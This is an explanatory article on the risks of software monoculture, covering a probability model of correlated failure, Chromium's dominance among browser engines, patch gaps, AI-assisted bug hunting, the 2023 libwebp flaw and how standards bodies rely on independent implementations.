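# Software monoculture: the risks of relying on one browser engine, one compiler or one runtime

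## What a software monoculture is and why it can fail all at once

A software monoculture exists when most users of a function depend on one implementation of it. The word comes from farming, where a monoculture is a field or region planted with one variety of one crop. Uniform crops are cheap to sow and harvest, but one disease can kill them all. Similarly, shared software costs less to write and maintain, but a single flaw, bad update or decision by its owner can affect everyone who uses it.

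A component is a piece of software that other software builds on or runs inside, such as an engine, a library or a compiler. A specification describes in writing what a piece of software must do, and an implementation is a program that does it. One specification can have many implementations, but they count as independent only if separate teams wrote them without reusing each other's code.

A browser engine is the part of a browser that turns web pages into what the user sees and runs their scripts. MDN's glossary entry *Rendering engine* lists Blink, Gecko, EdgeHTML and WebKit as examples. The specifications for web pages are public standards, including HTML for content and CSS for appearance. Google's Blink follows these standards so that a page works in any browser, as Chrome for Developers explains in *What is Blink?*. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus,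 2014) uses browsers as an example of "natural diversity", the variety that competition produces without anybody planning it. Counting brands overstates that variety, because Chrome, Edge and Opera all use Chromium, Google's open-source browser code, and therefore run Blink.

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions a processor can run. The specification it implements is the definition of the programming language. C, for example, has an international standard, which GCC and Clang both implement. Modern compilers consist of loosely coupled parts, as the University of Cambridge's *Modern Compiler Design* course teaches. The front end reads the source code, checks it against the rules of the language and produces an intermediate representation, a form that isn't specific to any one language. An optimizer rewrites that form to make the program faster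 or smaller. The back end produces machine code for one type of processor.

If a line of code multiplies a whole number by eight, the front ends for C and Rust can translate it into the same intermediate instruction. The optimizer may then replace the multiplication with a shift of three binary places, which gives the same answer with less computation. The back end for each type of chip, such as Intel or ARM, then produces that chip's own shift instruction.

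This division saves a great deal of work. Ten languages and five types of processor would need fifty separate translators, but with a common intermediate representation they need ten front ends and five back ends. Language experts and processor experts can also work separately, an advantage that *The Architecture of Open Source Applications* stresses in its chapter on LLVM. LLVM is a shared optimizer and set of back ends for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. When the project began, the implementations of Perl, Python, Ruby and Java had no code in common. But sharing code also means that a miscompilation, a compiler bug that makes a program behave differently from its correct source, can start in the shared half and appear in several languages at once.

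### A model of shared failure

Suppose N machines do the same job, and k independent implementations each run on N/k of them. Each implementation has a probability p of containing a flaw that disables every machine running it. The average loss is pN/k machines per implementation, or Np in total, whatever k is. The loss from each implementation is either N/k machines or none, so its variance is (N/k)²p(1−p). If the flaws are independent, the k variances add up to N²p(1−p)/k, so the spread around the average shrinks as k grows.

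With p = 0.1, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| Machines lost | One implementation | Four implementations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6561 |
| A quarter | 0 | 0.2916 |
| Half | 0 | 0.0486 |
| Three quarters | 0 | 0.0036 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The average loss is a tenth of the machines in both columns. Moving from one implementation to four cuts the chance of total loss from 0.1 to 0.0001 but raises the chance of some loss from 0.1 to about 0.34. Which column is better depends on how harm grows with the number of machines lost. A country can probably cope when a quarter of its hospitals lose their computers, because the others can take patients, but it may not cope when all of them do. In a network where an attacker who compromises one machine can take over the rest, the single implementation is safer, because any loss becomes a total loss.

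All of this assumes that flaws in different implementations are independent, which is doubtful in practice because experimenters have found that separately written programs share faults. If flaws tend to occur together, many systems fail at once from a shared cause more often than chance would predict, which is called correlated failure. If ρ is the correlation between any two implementations' flaws, the variance becomes N²p(1−p)(1+(k−1)ρ)/k. At ρ = 0.5, four implementations have 62.5 percent of the variance of one, compared with 25 percent under independence, and adding more implementations can never reduce it below half.

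Cowan (2003) pointed out in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* that variety defeats random, independent faults, but an intelligent adversary can break two different systems with roughly twice the effort of breaking one. Using two systems also roughly doubles the defender's effort.

Real markets do not split evenly, and nobody has settled how lopsided one must be to count as a monoculture. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* describes the usual test as knowing it when one sees it. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) borrows a better test from ecology, the "effective number of species", which is the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the actual mixture. Its desktop figures for June 2013 were 91.51 percent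 Windows, 7.20 percent Mac and 1.28 percent Linux, which comes to 1.386 effective systems. The world's 500 fastest supercomputers scored even lower, at 1.269, and their dominant system was free and open source, so a monoculture can form without a monopolist.

### Harms other than a crash

The model covers only simultaneous failure. Depending on one implementation can cause three other harms, even without an attacker or an outage.

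A monoculture gives control to the owner of the dominant program. In principle a standard binds every implementation equally, but developers test their work against the program most people use. The owner of a dominant browser engine can therefore add a feature or leave one out, and the rest of the web has to adjust. The written standard may then change to match the engine.

A monoculture also makes mistakes harder to find because there are no independent implementations to compare. If two independent compilers translate the same correct program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler has a bug or the specification is unclear. With only one compiler, a mistake can pass for correct behavior until other programs come to rely on it.

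A monoculture can also narrow research. A compiler researcher can test an idea on real programs in several languages almost immediately if it fits a popular intermediate representation. Otherwise the researcher must build far more before measuring anything, and may choose another idea.

A change can reduce one of these harms without reducing another. For example, handing a component to a neutral foundation weakens the owner's control, but a flaw in the component still affects just as many systems.

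### From potatoes to Windows

The best-known disaster behind the farming analogy is the Irish potato famine of 1845–49. Irish farmers grew a single variety, and the genetically identical plants succumbed to the same rot, as Schneier (2010) recalled in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. In a milder case in 1970, more than 70 percent of American farmers grew the same high-yield corn, and a blight destroyed more than 15 percent of North America's crop, according to Rosenzweig (2021) in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*. That loss was serious but far short of the model's all-or-nothing outcome.

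Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley applied the argument to computing in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997). They granted that identical machines behave consistently and are easier to debug and maintain. But identical machines also share every error, and an attack script that works on one is likely to work on thousands. They proposed keeping one program and making each copy slightly different, in ways that the rules of the programming language leave open, rather than writing a second operating system.

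Forrest and colleagues tried this against the buffer overflow, a common attack in which a program copies input into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. The excess overwrites the return address, a nearby value that determines which instruction runs next. To hit that value, an attacker must know its exact distance from the start of the space. The researchers modified GCC to add a random 8 to 64 bytes to every stack allocation larger than 16 bytes. In a small test, the change stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program and barely changed processor time in the two programs they timed. They noted that the hostile code still sat in a predictable place in memory, and that such randomization doesn't help when the flaw lies in what the program is designed to do.

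Six years later, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance endangered national infrastructure. By their figures, Windows made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They distinguished redundancy from diversification. Backup machines protect against random faults, but they are useless against an attack that can reach them all if they share the same vulnerability. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread through shared vulnerabilities, a pattern Geer and colleagues called cascade failure. They also argued that Microsoft kept the interfaces between its products so complex and poorly documented that it could change them at will while competitors could not use them.

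They proposed that no operating system should exceed 50 percent of the installed base in government or in a critical industry. They thought this would make the risk moot, but the model supports a weaker claim. If two systems each run half the machines and each fails with probability p = 0.1, the chance of total loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but only if they fail independently. The chance of some loss is then 0.19. The publisher also had an interest in the remedy, because it was a trade group close to most of Microsoft's major competitors, according to RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003).

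### The early replies

In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft defended standardization on cost. He observed that airlines standardize their fleets because uniform aircraft are cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than flying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (2003), he also questioned whether networks with different versions and configurations run "essentially the same software" at all.

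Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 paper, had moved some way towards this view by 2010. He wrote that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because machines with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus software and updates. A single system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that less expert people manage. A second system also gives an attacker another way into the network, just as a second implementation in the model raises the chance of some loss from 0.1 to 0.19.

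Sharing code also concentrates attention on it. When everyone runs the same code, a bug that one user reports can lead to a fix for all, and an hour of expert review protects more machines. If the extra scrutiny cut p from 0.1 to 0.05, a single implementation would halve the expected loss, which splitting the machines alone cannot do. Its chance of total loss would still be 500 times that of four independent implementations with p at 0.1.

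Popularity can push p the other way. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology-policy blog, used "monoculture penalty" for the extra malware that common products suffer because attackers prefer them and infections spread easily. People choosing a popular product consider their own penalty but have no reason to consider how much they increase it for everyone else, so a market can end up with too little variety even when each buyer chooses sensibly. Stamp (2004), in *Risks of Monoculture*, made a similar point about incentives after the Blaster worm infected more than 1.4 million Windows systems in under a month.

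Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, gave the most useful reply because they asked what kind of attack the defender faces. Their analysis came from an October 2007 workshop on a US Air Force plan to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. In the workshop's report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, they divided attacks into three classes. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in a machine's setup. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software. Trust attacks exploit the access that machines in a network grant each other.

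A monoculture helps against configuration attacks, since experts can prepare one setup and lock it down. It makes technology attacks worse, for the reason Geer and colleagues gave. Diversity makes trust attacks worse, because an attacker can pick the weakest of several different systems and use it to reach the others. Birman and Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops and add artificial diversity of the kind Forrest had proposed. Windows Vista already had one form of this diversity, placing parts of the operating system at random addresses in memory. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded that, in general, a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a very sensible defense.

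The advice assumed that configuration errors were the main source of vulnerability, but the workshop had no data to confirm this. Randomization also doesn't always stop an attack, and when it does, the program usually crashes, which is poor protection for a system that must stay running. It also can't fix a flaw in a standard, because every faithful implementation will contain that flaw.

They also asked only about attacks. Randomized copies still share one codebase and one owner, so a faulty update reaches every copy. If the compiler mistranslates a correct program, rearranging the compiled code in memory doesn't fix the error, and there is no second implementation to reveal it.

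## Chromium: one flaw across many browsers

At the start of 2013 the main desktop browsers ran on four engines. Internet Explorer used Trident, Firefox used Gecko, Opera used Presto, and Safari and Chrome shared WebKit. That February Opera announced that it would drop Presto and build its browser from Chromium's code. Two months later Google forked WebKit to create Blink, which Opera also adopted. Microsoft reworked Trident into EdgeHTML, then announced in December 2018 that it would rebuild Edge on Chromium, and released the result in January 2020. Opera and Microsoft had both been spending engineers' time making their engines handle pages that developers had tested mainly in other browsers.

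Google's Blink, Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko are the only browser engines that still have a large audience. *Homogeneity and Concentration in the Browser*, by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, cites a warning from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, that without Gecko, Google would be the only supplier of an engine for every kind of device. Apple's WebKit browser runs only on Apple's devices. DFRLab adds that people who choose Edge, Opera or the Russian Yandex Browser probably don't expect to depend on Google's code.

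### Counting engines instead of brands

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, counts the requests it handles from each browser. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) reports Cloudflare's figures for July to September 2026, excluding automated traffic.

| Browser | Share of human web traffic (%) | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 68.60 | Blink, but WebKit on iPhones |
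| Safari | 17.77 | WebKit |
| Edge | 6.93 | Blink |
| Firefox | 3.65 | Gecko, but WebKit on iPhones |
| Samsung Internet | 1.63 | Blink |
| Opera | 1.23 | Blink |

The four Blink brands add up to 78.4 percent, but that total is too high because Apple has long required iPhone browsers to use WebKit. Chrome on an iPhone is Google's interface around Apple's engine. Apple's iOS accounts for 19.34 percent of human traffic, and Chrome has about 25.1 percent of that, or 4.9 points. Counting those points as WebKit gives Blink roughly 73.5 percent, WebKit 22.6 and Gecko at most 3.65. By the ecological measure that Hernandez-Castro and Rossman used, the six brands are as diverse as about 2.7 equally popular browsers, and the three engines are only as diverse as about 2.0 equally popular engines. On desktop computers, Chrome and Edge alone account for 83.5 percent of traffic.

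These are shares of requests, so people who open more pages count for more. The shares also depend on the filter for automated traffic, because bots identify themselves as Chrome in 79.6 percent of their requests. Bots' share of all requests rose from about a third to two fifths during September 2026, and Cloudflare's classification of visitors as human changed with it.

A larger omission is the browser engine inside other programs. Cloudflare's *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* relies on browsers to identify themselves correctly and leaves WebViews out of its main count. A WebView is the engine a phone app uses to show a web page without opening a browser, and Cloudflare says WebViews produce a huge part of its data. On Android, the WebView is Chromium. Desktop programs such as Slack and Discord also include Chromium, through a toolkit called Electron, but the table has no row for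 them. Chromium's reach is therefore wider than 73.5 percent of browsing suggests, though these figures don't show by how much.

### From a bug report to a patched browser

A flaw in Chromium reaches the public in stages, and each stage has a different group of people racing to close it.

Google's own staff or tools may find the bug, or an outside researcher hoping for a reward may report it. Google keeps the report private while it checks that the bug is real, rates its severity and assigns it to a developer.

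The developer then writes a fix and adds it to Chromium's public source code, where anyone can read it. A skilled attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and write an attack on browsers that don't have the fix yet. Security people call this an n-day attack, whereas a zero-day attack uses a flaw before its maker has a fix.

Google then copies the fix into the version of Chrome that most people run, tests it and releases an update. Chrome downloads the update silently, but the old code keeps running until the user restarts the browser. Google's Chrome security team says in *Stronger with every update* (2026) that triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days, and warns that waiting for the restart can be a significant part of the risk.

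Microsoft, Opera, Brave and the other makers of Chromium browsers have to merge the corrected code with their own changes, test the result and release it. Google lets these companies apply for early access to security bugs. According to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, Google makes the bug reports public within about 14 weeks of the fix landing, so a product further behind than that is exposed to flaws whose explanations are public.

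Desktop programs built with Electron are the last to get Chromium's fixes. Electron updates its copy of Chromium, the developers of each program rebuild it with the new Electron, and each user installs the result. Every program carries its own copy, so someone with a fully patched Chrome may still have several old copies of Chromium on the same computer. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* advises companies that embed V8, Chromium's engine for running scripts, to take a new version every week without trying to judge which fixes matter. Copying individual fixes into an old version can fail, because the old code may differ too much or the fix may depend on removing a feature.

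Products that embed Chromium can also have flaws that Chrome lacks. Their developers may compile it with different settings or link it to different libraries, which can turn a bug that is harmless in Google's build into a security hole. Google labels and ships security fixes for its own configuration, so it is up to those developers to find the flaws that affect only their products.

### The patch gap

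The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in shared source code and reaching the users of products built on that code. Google's published figures use an earlier end point. *The Chromium Chronicle #32* (Ressler, 2023) defined the gap for Chrome's developers as the time from landing a fix to shipping it in Chrome's stable version.

By that definition, the median gap fell from 33 days in Chrome 76 to 15 days in Chrome 78, both released in 2019, according to a Google summary quoted in TechRadar's *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches*. Google achieved this by issuing security updates every two weeks. SC Media gives the earlier figure as an average of 35 days, possibly because it used a mean instead of a median. In 2023 Google moved to weekly updates, which it expected to deliver fixes 3.5 days sooner on average, 9to5Google reported.

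Simple arithmetic gives the same number. If updates go out every T days and fixes become ready at random times, the average fix waits T/2 days for the next update. Cutting T from 14 to 7 reduces the wait from 7 days to 3.5. Google has since begun a trial of two security updates a week, which would save another 1.75 days. The returns shrink because the wait was only about half of the 15-day gap. The other eight days or so went on testing and copying fixes between versions, which a faster timetable doesn't shorten. Google can send the most urgent fixes straight to the stable version, which is presumably how it cuts the gap to one or two days.

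On 14 April 2021, a researcher called Frust published a working attack on a flaw in V8. Google's developers had already fixed the flaw in V8's public code, but the fix had not reached Chromium or any browser that uses it, so Chrome, Edge, Brave, Vivaldi and Opera were all vulnerable. Google released its update the following Tuesday, according to Vumetric's *Update Your Chrome Browser ASAP to Patch a Week Old Public Exploit* (2021). Switching between these browsers would not have protected a user, because all five were waiting for the same fix.

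Attackers also find some flaws first. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 10 November 2026 that Google had fixed the eighth Chrome flaw that year that attackers had used before a patch existed. Someone had anonymously reported it to Google four days earlier. The bug was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and an attacker may be able to put something else there.

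An earlier flaw, in September, was in V8. The update that closed it contained 230 fixes, according to Markovic's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.) The News International noted in *Google fixes Chrome security flaw already being used against users* (2026) that other Chromium browsers were also exposed. The year's count of eight is a minimum, since Google admits it can't see every attack.

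### AI searches and the flood of fixes

Eight is also small compared with the number of flaws that defenders found. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. By the end of July it had fixed over 1,800 that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. The pace stayed high in August, when Google (2026) listed 327 security fixes for Chrome 152.

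Google attributes the surge to AI. Early in 2026 it used its Gemini model to search Chrome's code through an agent harness, a program that lets a model use tools, test its guesses and discard the wrong ones. One bug it found had gone unnoticed for more than 13 years. An attacker who already controlled the part of Chrome that displays pages could have used it to trick the rest of the browser into reading files on the user's computer. Outside researchers also used AI, and by March Google had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Google did not break down the 1,072 by how they were found, but other methods found some of them. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to see what breaks, remains especially good at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the code.

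Mozilla published a fuller account for Firefox. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* quotes its announcement that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The harness prompted a model to search a given file and build a test that triggered the bug, which filtered out plausible but false reports. One of the published bugs was 20 years old.

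Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla's staff found 111. About a third of those 111 came from the same model and another third from other models, so Mozilla's own use of AI accounts for roughly 345 of the 423, or four in five. In November OpenAI sent Mozilla 81 more that it had found with its GPT-6 Cyber model, along with suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

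These totals are a poor basis for ranking the two browsers. Companies don't have to register flaws that they find themselves, and Mozilla long grouped many internal finds under one catalogue number before it began listing each separately. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such counts alone are a poor measure of security. A high count can result from bad code or a thorough search. A high-severity bug is also not always enough for an attack. Both browsers run page content inside a sandbox, a process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw to get out.

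Searching Chromium for flaws improves every product that keeps up with its fixes. But each fix is public, and a program still running the code of Chrome 148 may lack more than a thousand fixes that attackers can study. AI makes them easier to study. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reported that Mozilla had seen signs that the AI model GLM-5.3 could turn a Firefox patch into an attack on older versions. A two-week gap was tolerable when only a few experts could do that work that quickly.

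Both makers have responded by releasing new versions more often. Google moved Chrome to a new major version every two weeks from September 2026, as SecurityWeek reported in advance, and Mozilla shortened Firefox's cycle the same month. Faster releases also carry a risk in a monoculture, because an update that breaks something reaches everyone who installs it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the large number of flaws found by AI could lead to more outages if companies handle them badly. Google reduces this risk by rolling out each new version over days or weeks, so that it can catch faults before they reach every machine, but this leaves some machines unpatched for longer.

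### The libwebp flaw of 2023

Switching from Chromium to Firefox or Safari would have protected users from most of the flaws above, but not from the one that attackers exploited in September 2023, which Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software had in common.

WebP is an image format that Google introduced in 2010. Google also maintains libwebp, the library that turns WebP files into pixels, which other companies use freely. The flaw, CVE-2023-4863, was in libwebp's code for images compressed without loss of detail. This compression uses Huffman codes, which give short strings of bits to common values and longer strings to rare ones. The decoder builds lookup tables to turn each string back into a value quickly. The first table handles codes of up to eight bits, and its entries for longer codes point to further tables.

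The image file supplies the code lengths, so whoever made the file chooses them. Google's developers had calculated in advance the largest tables that any valid set of codes could require. In the simplest case, these were 630 entries each for red, blue and transparency, 410 for the distances used in copying repeated parts of the picture, and 654 for green and some related values. libwebp set aside memory for exactly that total, 3 × 630 + 410 + 654 = 2,954 entries.

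The arithmetic was right for valid files, but libwebp checked whether a set of codes was complete only after writing the table. An attacker could supply four tables of the maximum size and then an incomplete set of codes that needed more room than any valid one, which made the decoder write past the end of its memory. A careful attacker could use this buffer overflow to take control of the program. It was like the overflows that Forrest and colleagues studied, though in a different region of memory. The corrected version of libwebp calculates the size of each table before writing it.

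Google had fuzzed libwebp for years without finding this flaw. Random changes to an image almost never produce several tables of exactly the maximum size followed by one that is invalid in the way needed to trigger it.

Apple's security team and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported the flaw to Google on 6 September. Citizen Lab had examined the iPhone of an employee of a civil society organisation in Washington and found an attack that used malicious images to install the Pegasus spyware. Apple gave the flaw in its own image software a separate number, CVE-2023-41064, but outside researchers compared the fixes and concluded that it was almost certainly the same bug.

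| Date in 2023 | Who acted | What they fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Apple | iPhones, iPads and current Macs |
| 11 September | Google | Chrome |
| 11 September | Apple | Older iPhones and Macs |
| 12 September | Mozilla | Firefox and the Thunderbird mail program |
| 12 September | Microsoft | Edge |
| 13 September | Google | The libwebp library itself, version 1.3.2 |
| 2 October | Microsoft | Announced fixed versions of Teams, Skype and its WebP add-on for Windows |

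Opera, Brave and Vivaldi also updated within days, but other software took longer. Electron's maintainers issued corrected versions in the same week, but the developers of each Electron program then had to rebuild and release it. On Linux, where many programs use one system-wide copy of a library, a single update from the distributor fixed every program that used the shared copy, but not those that carried their own.

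The first public entry for the flaw made it harder to know who was affected, because it described a flaw in Google Chrome and did not name libwebp as the faulty product. A company that searched its computers for old versions of Chrome could conclude that it was safe while its chat program still contained the bug. On 25 September Google registered a second entry, CVE-2023-5129, for the library, with the maximum severity score of 10. The second entry was soon withdrawn as a duplicate, and the original was widened to cover libwebp.

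Having three engines gave no protection because they all used the same library, libwebp, to decode WebP images, even though separate teams had written the code that lays out pages and runs scripts. A browser maker that had written its own WebP decoder would probably have avoided the flaw, since it came from libwebp's memory handling and not from the WebP specification.

In the model from the first section, two independent engines, each with a 0.1 chance of a disabling flaw, fail together with probability 0.01. Adding a shared library with a 0.02 chance of a flaw that disables both raises the chance of total loss to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.0298, about three times as high. With four engines sharing the library, the chance would still be 0.0201, nearly all of it from the library. The numbers are invented, but a shared part accounts for most of the risk whenever it is more likely to fail than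 all the separate parts are to fail together.

Google's video library, libvpx, had a similar problem to libwebp. On 27 September 2023 Google fixed CVE-2023-5217, another flaw that attackers were already using, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox a day later.

### What a shared engine buys

Rohan Kumar, a blogger who writes as Seirdy, drew nearly the opposite lesson from this kind of reuse. In a passage that OSnews quoted, Kumar listed the Chromium libraries inside Safari and Firefox, including libwebp, libvpx, the WebRTC code for video calls, much of Safari's cryptography and Firefox's 2D drawing code. Firefox's recent security design also follows Chromium's by running separate sites in separate processes. If Google didn't do this work, Mozilla would have to do it with far fewer people.

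The September 2023 timeline partly supports Kumar. Google had already written the libwebp fix, so Mozilla was able to ship it one day after Google did. Sharing the library spread the fix almost as efficiently as it had spread the flaw. If Mozilla had written its own decoders for WebP, video and fonts, it would also have had to test all of them itself.

Google continuously searches Chromium for vulnerabilities with fuzzing and AI, and pays outside researchers to report them. In May 2026, automatic checks on new code stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching a release. Google also tries to remove whole classes of bug. Most of Chromium is in C++, which doesn't prevent a program from misusing memory. MiraclePtr, a special pointer type, makes many use-after-free bugs useless to an attacker, and about 97 percent of Google's own Chrome code now compiles cleanly under strict warnings against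 unsafe buffers. Google is moving parts with a bad record, such as image decoders and font code, to Rust, which is designed to rule out most memory errors. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) describes an experiment with moving a central part of Chrome's site-isolation checks to Rust as well.

Every browser that keeps up with Chromium gets most of this work for free. DFRLab gives the industry's version of the argument, which is that large market shares pay for large security teams, while hundreds of small browsers would each have less money and expertise.

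The argument's weakness is that it considers only the safety of individual users. As in the first section's model, better-tested shared code can make each Firefox user safer while making it more likely that every browser fails at once. Mozilla is accountable to its own users and has good reason to share code, but nobody in particular is accountable for a simultaneous failure.

Developers can reduce that conflict by reusing a library without trusting it. Mozilla does this with RLBox, which confines a library within Firefox so that a flaw in it can't easily corrupt the rest of the program. When Mozilla introduced RLBox in 2021, it covered five libraries, not including libwebp. The confinement isn't perfect either, since one of the bugs Claude Mythos Preview found allowed an escape from it.

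Google also depends on other people's code. Chromium and its related projects have more than 2,300 outside dependencies, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. Google is moving them to automatic updates, which bring in both fixes for known holes and outside projects' mistakes sooner. OSnews was not persuaded by Kumar and would prefer a web that adds features more slowly. That view also has some merit on security grounds, because WebP and video calls became targets only after browsers supported them.

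### Is a small engine safer?

Chrome's dominance makes it a more attractive target than Firefox for attackers who want as many victims as possible. Chrome carries about 19 times as much human traffic, so if each victim is worth the same, an attack on Firefox gives the same return on investment only if it costs a nineteenth as much to develop.

A browser's small market share does not protect people whom attackers target individually. Spyware customers want to reach specific people and will pay for an exploit for whichever browser those people use. Tor Browser, which journalists and dissidents use to hide their location, is a modified Firefox. In October 2024 Mozilla patched CVE-2024-9680, a Firefox flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Despite Firefox's small market share, the fix shipped about 25 hours after the security company ESET reported the flaw.

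Defending its browser does take proportionally more of Mozilla's effort. Security fixes took 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort in late 2026, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). More than 100 people contributed code to the spring effort. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Mozilla free use of their models, and a less famous project might not get the same offer.

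The spring searches also found evidence that a small team can build strong defences. Researchers had earlier escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which scripts create objects. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser. In the logs of the AI searches, its engineers found many failed attempts by the models to use this route.

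A small engine probably attracts fewer attacks but has fewer resources for defense, and which effect matters more depends on the user. Firefox's small audience is a real advantage for someone worried about mass attacks, but it is little help to someone a government wants to watch. Cheaper AI-made attacks would weaken the advantage for everyone, because small audiences would become worth attacking.

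A separate engine can also have a similar flaw without sharing the same code. In March 2025 Google fixed CVE-2025-2783, a flaw that attackers were using to escape Chrome's sandbox on Windows. Mozilla's developers looked for the same pattern in the code that Firefox's processes use to communicate, and found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-2857. They released a fix two days after Google's.

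## Who decides how the web works when one engine dominates

Google, Apple and Mozilla write separate engines, but a web page has to work the same way in all three, so their developers negotiate what each feature should do. They do much of this in standards bodies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the standards for CSS and many other features. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla steer the WHATWG, which maintains the HTML standard.

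### Why standards bodies want two implementations

Before the W3C finalises a specification, the working group behind it has to show that people can implement it. Many groups require two independent implementations of every feature, and the CSS group doesn't count programs as independent if they share the relevant code. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the rules for moving data across the internet, has a similar requirement for its highest grade of standard. The WHATWG applies its test earlier and won't normally add a feature to HTML unless at least two browser makers support the addition.

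Comparing independent implementations exposes gaps in a specification as well as bugs in programs. Suppose a specification requires browsers to sort names alphabetically but has no rule for accents. If one browser puts É next to E and another puts it after Z, the difference reveals the missing rule. With only one implementation, websites come to rely on its choice, and a newcomer can no longer build a working browser from the specification alone.

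The two-implementation rule also limits the power of any one company. With three engines, a proposal can still pass if one company refuses to implement it. If Mozilla gave up Gecko, Google and Apple would each have a veto. If only Blink remained, no proposal could pass the CSS group's test, however many companies shipped Blink.

Web SQL failed that test because Apple, Google and Opera all added it to their browsers using the same program, a small, free database library called SQLite. Web SQL let a web page keep a database on the user's computer and search it with SQL, the usual language for querying databases. A mail site could use it to let people search old messages offline.

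The draft Web SQL specification required browsers to accept whatever SQL version 3.6.19 of SQLite accepted, instead of defining the language itself. SQLite has quirks that most databases lack. For example, it will normally store the word "hello" in a column meant for whole numbers, where others report an error. A team writing a second implementation would have had to find and copy every such quirk. Mozilla refused to add Web SQL for this reason, although Firefox already used SQLite internally.

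In November 2010 the W3C stopped work on Web SQL, explaining that every interested implementer had used SQLite and that it needed independent implementations to continue. Browser makers turned to IndexedDB, which stores objects under keys and has no query language. Its specification defines what a page can store and retrieve, but lets each browser choose how to store it. Mozilla built it on SQLite, and Google built it on LevelDB.

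This decision made work harder for developers, because IndexedDB is more awkward to use than Web SQL. Many of them would happily have depended on SQLite, which is reliable and extremely well tested. But in December 2018, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent announced bugs in SQLite that a malicious page could exploit through Web SQL in Chromium browsers. Firefox did not support Web SQL, so pages could not exploit the bugs that way. Apple dropped the feature in 2019, and Google began switching it off for everyone in 2023. Developers who want SQLite today can send their own copy to the browser as WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run programs written in languages such as C.

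### How an engine becomes the standard in practice

The W3C can refuse to endorse a feature, but it can't make website developers test their sites in several browsers. Testing costs money, and the return depends on how many visitors use each engine.

Suppose a hypothetical online shop has sales of $1 million a year, its pages don't work properly in any engine that its developers haven't tested, and a fifth of the affected customers give up. At the market shares in the previous section, ignoring WebKit would cost the shop about $45,000 a year and ignoring Gecko about $7,300. If testing in each engine costs $10,000, the shop will test in WebKit and skip Gecko. Some of its Firefox customers will then open the page in Chrome, find that it works and keep using Chrome. Gecko's share falls, even if nobody intends to harm Firefox, and the next shop has even less reason to test in it.

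Apple's engine once benefited from the same cycle. Browser makers used to put their own prefix on experimental CSS features, so WebKit's version began with "-webkit-". When iPhones dominated mobile browsing, many developers wrote only the WebKit version, and their pages looked broken in other browsers. Opera began to accept some of these prefixed names in 2012, and Firefox followed in 2016. A WHATWG standard now lists the "-webkit-" names every browser needs to support.

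The owner of a popular engine can also ship a feature without waiting for other browser makers to agree. Google added WebUSB to Chrome in 2017. It lets a page exchange data with USB devices plugged into the computer. Mozilla and Apple declined to adopt it because they considered it dangerous. Sites that used WebUSB worked in Chrome but not in Firefox, and a visitor could easily mistake this for a fault in Firefox.

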